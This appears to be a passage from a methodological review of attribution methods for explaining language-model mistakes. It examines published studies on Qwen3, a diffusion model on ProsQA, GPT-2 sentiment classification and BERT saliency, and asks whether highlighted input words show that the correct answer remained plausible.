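Two annotators judged whether each attribution map explained the failure. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input token scores were enough to explain most failures. An appendix gives counts for 57 failures, none from GAIA2, and the input scores explained 34 of the 57.

On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even after the researchers had traced the scores through the network's layers. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. The cause probably lies in how the network computes the power, which scores for input words can't show.

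The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words. Annotators checked 20 IFEval failures and found this pattern alone in 14, too much weight on irrelevant words alone in one, and both patterns in five. For example, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against writing one, but its attribution score wasn't negative.

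Someone who infers that a model still finds a rejected answer plausible starts from an error in which the words for the correct answer stand out in the attributions. In most of these failures, the annotators found the opposite. Multiple-choice questions may differ because their prompts contain the text of the correct option.

These judgements were hard to make consistently. Before the annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on the pattern in 39 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 83 percent of 24 EvalPlus cases.

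Saying that a word got "too little weight" also partly restates the error. If the scores add up to a margin that favours the wrong token, the words that favour the right token must have contributed less than the rest. The annotators meant something stronger, that a crucial word's score was clearly inadequate, but they had no fixed standard for what was adequate.

The case study in *diagNNose*, in which the model DistilRoBERTa wrongly completed "The athletes above Barbara" with "approves", has the same weakness. *diagNNose* concludes that a model with a thorough grasp of grammar would have given "athletes" a larger contribution. That may be true, but checking it requires measuring the contribution of "athletes" in sentences the model gets right. The accuracy figures are better evidence of how plausible the model found the correct verb. When a singular name came between a plural subject and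 its verb, the model chose correctly only 32 percent of the time, so it leaned systematically towards the singular. In simple sentences such as "The athletes approve", it was always right.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the smallest model's IFEval failures. Their scores for the instruction were clearly negative, meaning the instruction now favoured the better token. The margins of Olmo-3-7B-Think also fell during training. The researchers take this as evidence of genuine improvement.

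Some of this result follows from how the researchers set up the comparison. If the scores add up even roughly to the margin, they must become more negative overall when the margin does. The researchers also chose failures in which the smallest model, or an early version of Olmo, preferred the wrong token by more than one logit, so almost any other model would prefer the wrong token by less on those cases, on average.

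### Errors that a single word can undo

In 60 of the failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This took 1.7 masked tokens on average, compared with 3.7 when they used a plain gradient method to choose which tokens to mask. The scores therefore identified input tokens that the error depended on.

The test's results do not show that the correct answer lost narrowly, because even a very large margin can depend on one piece of text, as in constructed model 2. The test also counted a failure as fixed when any other token took first place, even if that token was incorrect.

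The researchers also explained 12 failures again, using three other alternatives for each. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same, which they take as a sign that their conclusions are stable. This overlap is also a reason for caution when making claims about one particular rejected answer, because the high positive scores mostly show what supported the wrong token and would look much the same whichever answer the analyst had contrasted it with. Support for the alternative would appear in the negative scores, which this comparison doesn't cover.

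The missing sign may also explain why two results for the comma example seem to conflict. In the main analysis, "commas" carries too little weight, but in a comparison of methods on the same prompt, the researchers report high importance for "not allowed" and "commas". Both can be true if the scores were positive, meaning that the word "commas" made a comma more likely. A reader who saw the word highlighted without its sign would then wrongly take it as support for obeying the rule.

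### The correct facts stand out in right and wrong answers alike

If marked words from the correct answer showed which answer a model favored, they should stand out more when it answers correctly. Aswal and Hudelot (2026) tested this in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Their method applies integrated gradients at each layer and step, with the masked prompt as the baseline.

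The questions come from ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. The prompt lists facts such as "Every jelpus is a tumpus" and asks, for instance, whether Rex is a rompus or a lempus. A chain of facts leads from Rex to the correct category, and the other facts are distractors. Aswal and Hudelot trained DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters, on 17,886 such questions and tested it on 500. It succeeded on 286 and chose the wrong option on 69. They excluded the other 145 outputs, which named the wrong subject or a category that wasn't on offer. (Another table in the paper gives 275, 64 and 161. The model samples its answers at random, so the counts may come from different runs.)

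The target was contrastive. Aswal and Hudelot explained the log-probability of the correct answer sentence minus that of the same sentence with the wrong option. They then measured how strongly the positive scores concentrated on the correct chain:

excess = (positive score on the correct chain / positive score on all facts) − (tokens in the correct chain / tokens in all facts)

An excess of zero means that the correct chain received the share of attribution expected from its length. The average excess was 0.150 for successes and 0.138 for failures. For randomly chosen facts, the average was −0.020, and 95 percent of the values lay below 0.075. The correct chain therefore had a clearly higher excess than random facts, by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. A random success had a higher excess than a random failure 52.4 percent of the time, where 50 percent means no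 difference (p = 0.53). With only 69 failures, that figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The meaning of the 0.138 is unclear because the paper doesn't specify which sign convention it uses here. For failures, Aswal and Hudelot reverse the scores in some analyses so that positive values favour the option the model gave, and they may have done so here. If they did, the marked words in the correct chain supported the wrong answer. Otherwise, support for the correct option came mainly from the correct chain, even when the model rejected that option. Either way, seeing those words marked would not help a reader guess which option the model chose.

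The inference could still hold, because the correct option may have been a close second in all 69 failures. The paper doesn't report that option's probability in those cases. The excess can't show whether it was a close second, because it measures where the support fell, not how much there was. An analyst could test this by comparing the excess in failures where the correct option had a high probability with the excess in failures where it had a low one.

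Repetition of the answer word may explain part of the result. In the successes, the scores rose along the chain and were highest for the last fact, which names the correct option. That fact contains the word whose probability the method is explaining, so it could score highly even if the model had not followed the chain. The random facts match the chain in number, but few of them would name the option. A stricter control would add a fact that mentions the correct category without connecting it to Rex.

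In the failures, the facts that the model cited in its own reasoning, which made up the wrong chain, also scored well above the remaining facts. On 42 failures, Aswal and Hudelot compared the cited chain with the correct chain at the places where they differed, and found no clear difference in their scores (p = 0.52). A reader who looked only for high scores on words from the correct chain would overlook similarly high scores on the chain that led to the error.

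They conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it answers wrongly, so its errors lie in how it uses them. This holds at most for errors in which the model gave one of the two options. The 145 excluded outputs make up two thirds of its errors, and in those the attributions may have fallen on the wrong facts. The model is also small and was trained on thousands of puzzles with the same structure, which may have taught it to use chains of this kind in every prompt. A large general model could behave differently. The numerical accuracy of the attributions is also uncertain, because the detailed accuracy checks use 200 and 1,000 integration steps, while the analyses use 12.

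In another experiment in the same paper, the model's probabilities showed something that a summary of the attributions did not. After separate training, the model had to say whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It said "Yes" too often, and was right on 91 percent of the pairs with the same meaning but only 36 percent of the others. Aswal and Hudelot compared how deep in the network "Yes" and "No" drew on the prompt, and found that the attributions centred on layer 7 of 24 for both. But the model was confident in "Yes" from the first step, while the probability of its "No" answers started just above one half and fell slightly towards the end. When the model answered "No", the rejected "Yes" could therefore still have had close to half the probability, which the depth of the attributions did not show.

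### Misclassified film reviews

Whether an explanation shows any evidence for the rejected answer can depend entirely on the attribution method. In *Progressive Inference*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with negative film reviews that a version of GPT-2 had classified as positive. They scored each sentence for its contribution to the predicted class, "positive". A sentence with a negative score counts against that class and, because there are only two classes, in favour of the correct one.

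For two such reviews, they compared eight methods:

| Methods | Sentences against the prediction |
|---|---|
| Last-layer attention, and a method combining attention with gradients | None marked |
| Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients | Marked, but not in line with what the sentences say |
| Kernel SHAP and the two new methods | Marked in line with what the sentences say |

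Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from randomly masked inputs. The new methods use the fact that GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its prediction after each sentence depends only on the text so far. The simpler method scores a sentence by how much the prediction changes when that sentence is added. The other repeats this with parts of the review masked and combines the results.

These explanations would give readers quite different ideas of the same error, even though the probability of "negative" was the same in both cases. The attention method would make "negative" seem to have had no support at all, since attention weights can't be below zero, while Kernel SHAP would make the choice seem close.

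The comparison measures whether each method's scores match the sentiment people see in each sentence, so it tests how plausible the scores are to people. The model may have treated a sarcastic sentence as praise. Kariyappa and colleagues also ran a test that depends on the model. They started with a fully masked review and revealed its sentences in order, beginning with the one that the method scored as lowering the correct class's probability most. They then averaged that probability over the steps, with a lower average being better. Over 500 reviews, the more elaborate new method averaged 0.61, Kernel SHAP 0.69, integrated gradients 0.82 and a random order 0.86. This is better evidence that some methods find opposing sentences and others mostly don't. But the classifier was right on 94 percent of reviews, so the averages are weak evidence about errors in particular.

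### What people can guess from the highlighted words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, tested whether the words with the highest attribution scores in a misclassified text point to its correct label. They showed crowdworkers only those words and asked for the label, with "I don't know" as an option. Five workers judged each set of words, and a text counted as recognised if the correct label got the most votes. The classifiers were versions of BERT, and the texts were film reviews and news articles on four topics.

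For the news articles, the table gives the number recognised out of 100:

| Words shown | Misclassified, integrated gradients | Misclassified, random words | Correctly classified, integrated gradients | Correctly classified, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 79 | 46 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 81 | 57 |
| 20 | 37 | 26 | 87 | 70 |
| 30 | 34 | 23 | 79 | 77 |
| 40 | 26 | 24 | 80 | 73 |

With five words from integrated gradients, people recognised the correct topic of half the articles that the model had got wrong. They recognised the topic of 15 articles with five random words, and of 18 to 29 with five words from the other six methods. The advantage of integrated gradients had almost disappeared at 40 words. On misclassified film reviews, it had hardly any advantage even at five words. People recognised the correct answer for 21 reviews with its words and for 19 with random words.

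How to interpret the result on the 50 articles depends on which class the researchers explained. Integrated gradients needs a target class, but they describe their settings only as a software library's defaults. If they explained the correct topic, the method was set up to find words that favour it, so its success is unsurprising. If they explained the predicted topic, people identified the correct topic from words that supported the wrong one. That could happen with articles that fit two topics, such as a business story about a technology company.

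A different attribution method would also have given different words the highest scores. On 100 film reviews, any two methods usually shared between 28 and 58 percent of their 40 highest-scoring words. Only gradient times input and DeepLIFT, a related method, shared more, at 87 percent.

### Published readings close to the inference

Lu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did well on the misclassified articles because it may highlight important words that the model could learn. This resembles inferring residual plausibility from retained words, since it treats words of the correct topic as a sign that the model nearly got the topic right. But it is a more cautious claim, because a word the model could learn from may not have given the correct topic any probability. Lu and colleagues also draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, that the model had failed to highlight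 the right words, because people recognised far fewer misclassified texts overall.

Supporting even the cautious claim would require naming the target class and reporting the probability of the correct topic for each article. It would also require counting how often the five words led people to the two remaining topics. If the words often led people to those topics too, they would show little about the correct one.

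Aswal and Hudelot come close in a different way, saying that the model locates the right chain of facts despite its wrong answer. Their method and contrastive target fit the question much better, and they compare failures with successes, which few studies do. They don't claim that the correct option was still plausible, and drawing that conclusion from their results would require the option's probability and a control for repetition. They describe attributions as hypotheses that still need testing by intervention.

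None of these studies reports whether explanations keep the correct answer's words more often when that answer has a higher probability, which would be the most direct test of the inference. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* already has a margin and a set of signed scores for each failure, which are enough to calculate this correlation, although its filter would leave out the near-ties.

### One failure taken through the checks

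One of their IFEval failures is a good case for the full set of checks, because the words of the correct answer do stand out. The user asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request, but instead of then beginning its answer, it wrote "First", the first word of the next sentence in the user's message. The researchers chose the opening brackets, "<<", as the better token.

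| Check | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model made the error | It wrote "First", and annotators accepted this as the earliest wrong token | Met |
| Standing of the better token | Margin of 5.25 logits | Met |
| Target of the attribution | Logit of "First" minus logit of "<<" | Met |
| Sign of the scores | "<<" and "brackets" in the prompt have substantial negative scores, so they favoured "<<" | Met |
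| What the explanation had to preserve | The method scores every token and doesn't select a subset | Not applicable |
| Comparison with other rejected tokens | Only "<<" appears for this failure | Unknown |
| Comparison with correct answers by the same model | None reported | Unknown |
| Reordered or replaced text | None reported | Unknown |
| Randomised weights | None reported | Unknown |
| Second attribution method | Similar performance on a sample of 60 failures, with no result for this one | Unknown |
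| Evidence from inside the model | Scores traced through the layers, without an intervention | Partly met |

A margin of 5.25 means that "<<" had at most 0.5 percent of the probability. The highlighted words "<<" and "brackets" did favour the brackets, but a reader who concluded from them that the model had nearly written the brackets would be wrong. As in constructed model 2, the support for the correct option was real but much weaker than the support for the wrong one.

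The 0.5 percent applies to a single token. The user had also asked for the word "brand" before each name, so an answer opening with "Brand" would arguably have been correct too. To find out how plausible a correct answer was, an analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all acceptable openings.

The unknown checks matter less for this conclusion than for the claim that "<<" and "brackets" favoured the better token. A simple replacement test would be to change the user's message to ask for curly brackets. The logit of "<<" should then fall, and the negative scores should move to the new symbols.

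In the trace through the layers, the score of "<<" rises from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute size at layer 16 and overtakes that of "First", which wins in the later layers. The scores at a layer measure how much the activations there contribute to the final margin, so this rise doesn't show that the model preferred the correct token at that point. To find out which token was ahead, an analyst would have to convert the activations at layer 16 into token probabilities.
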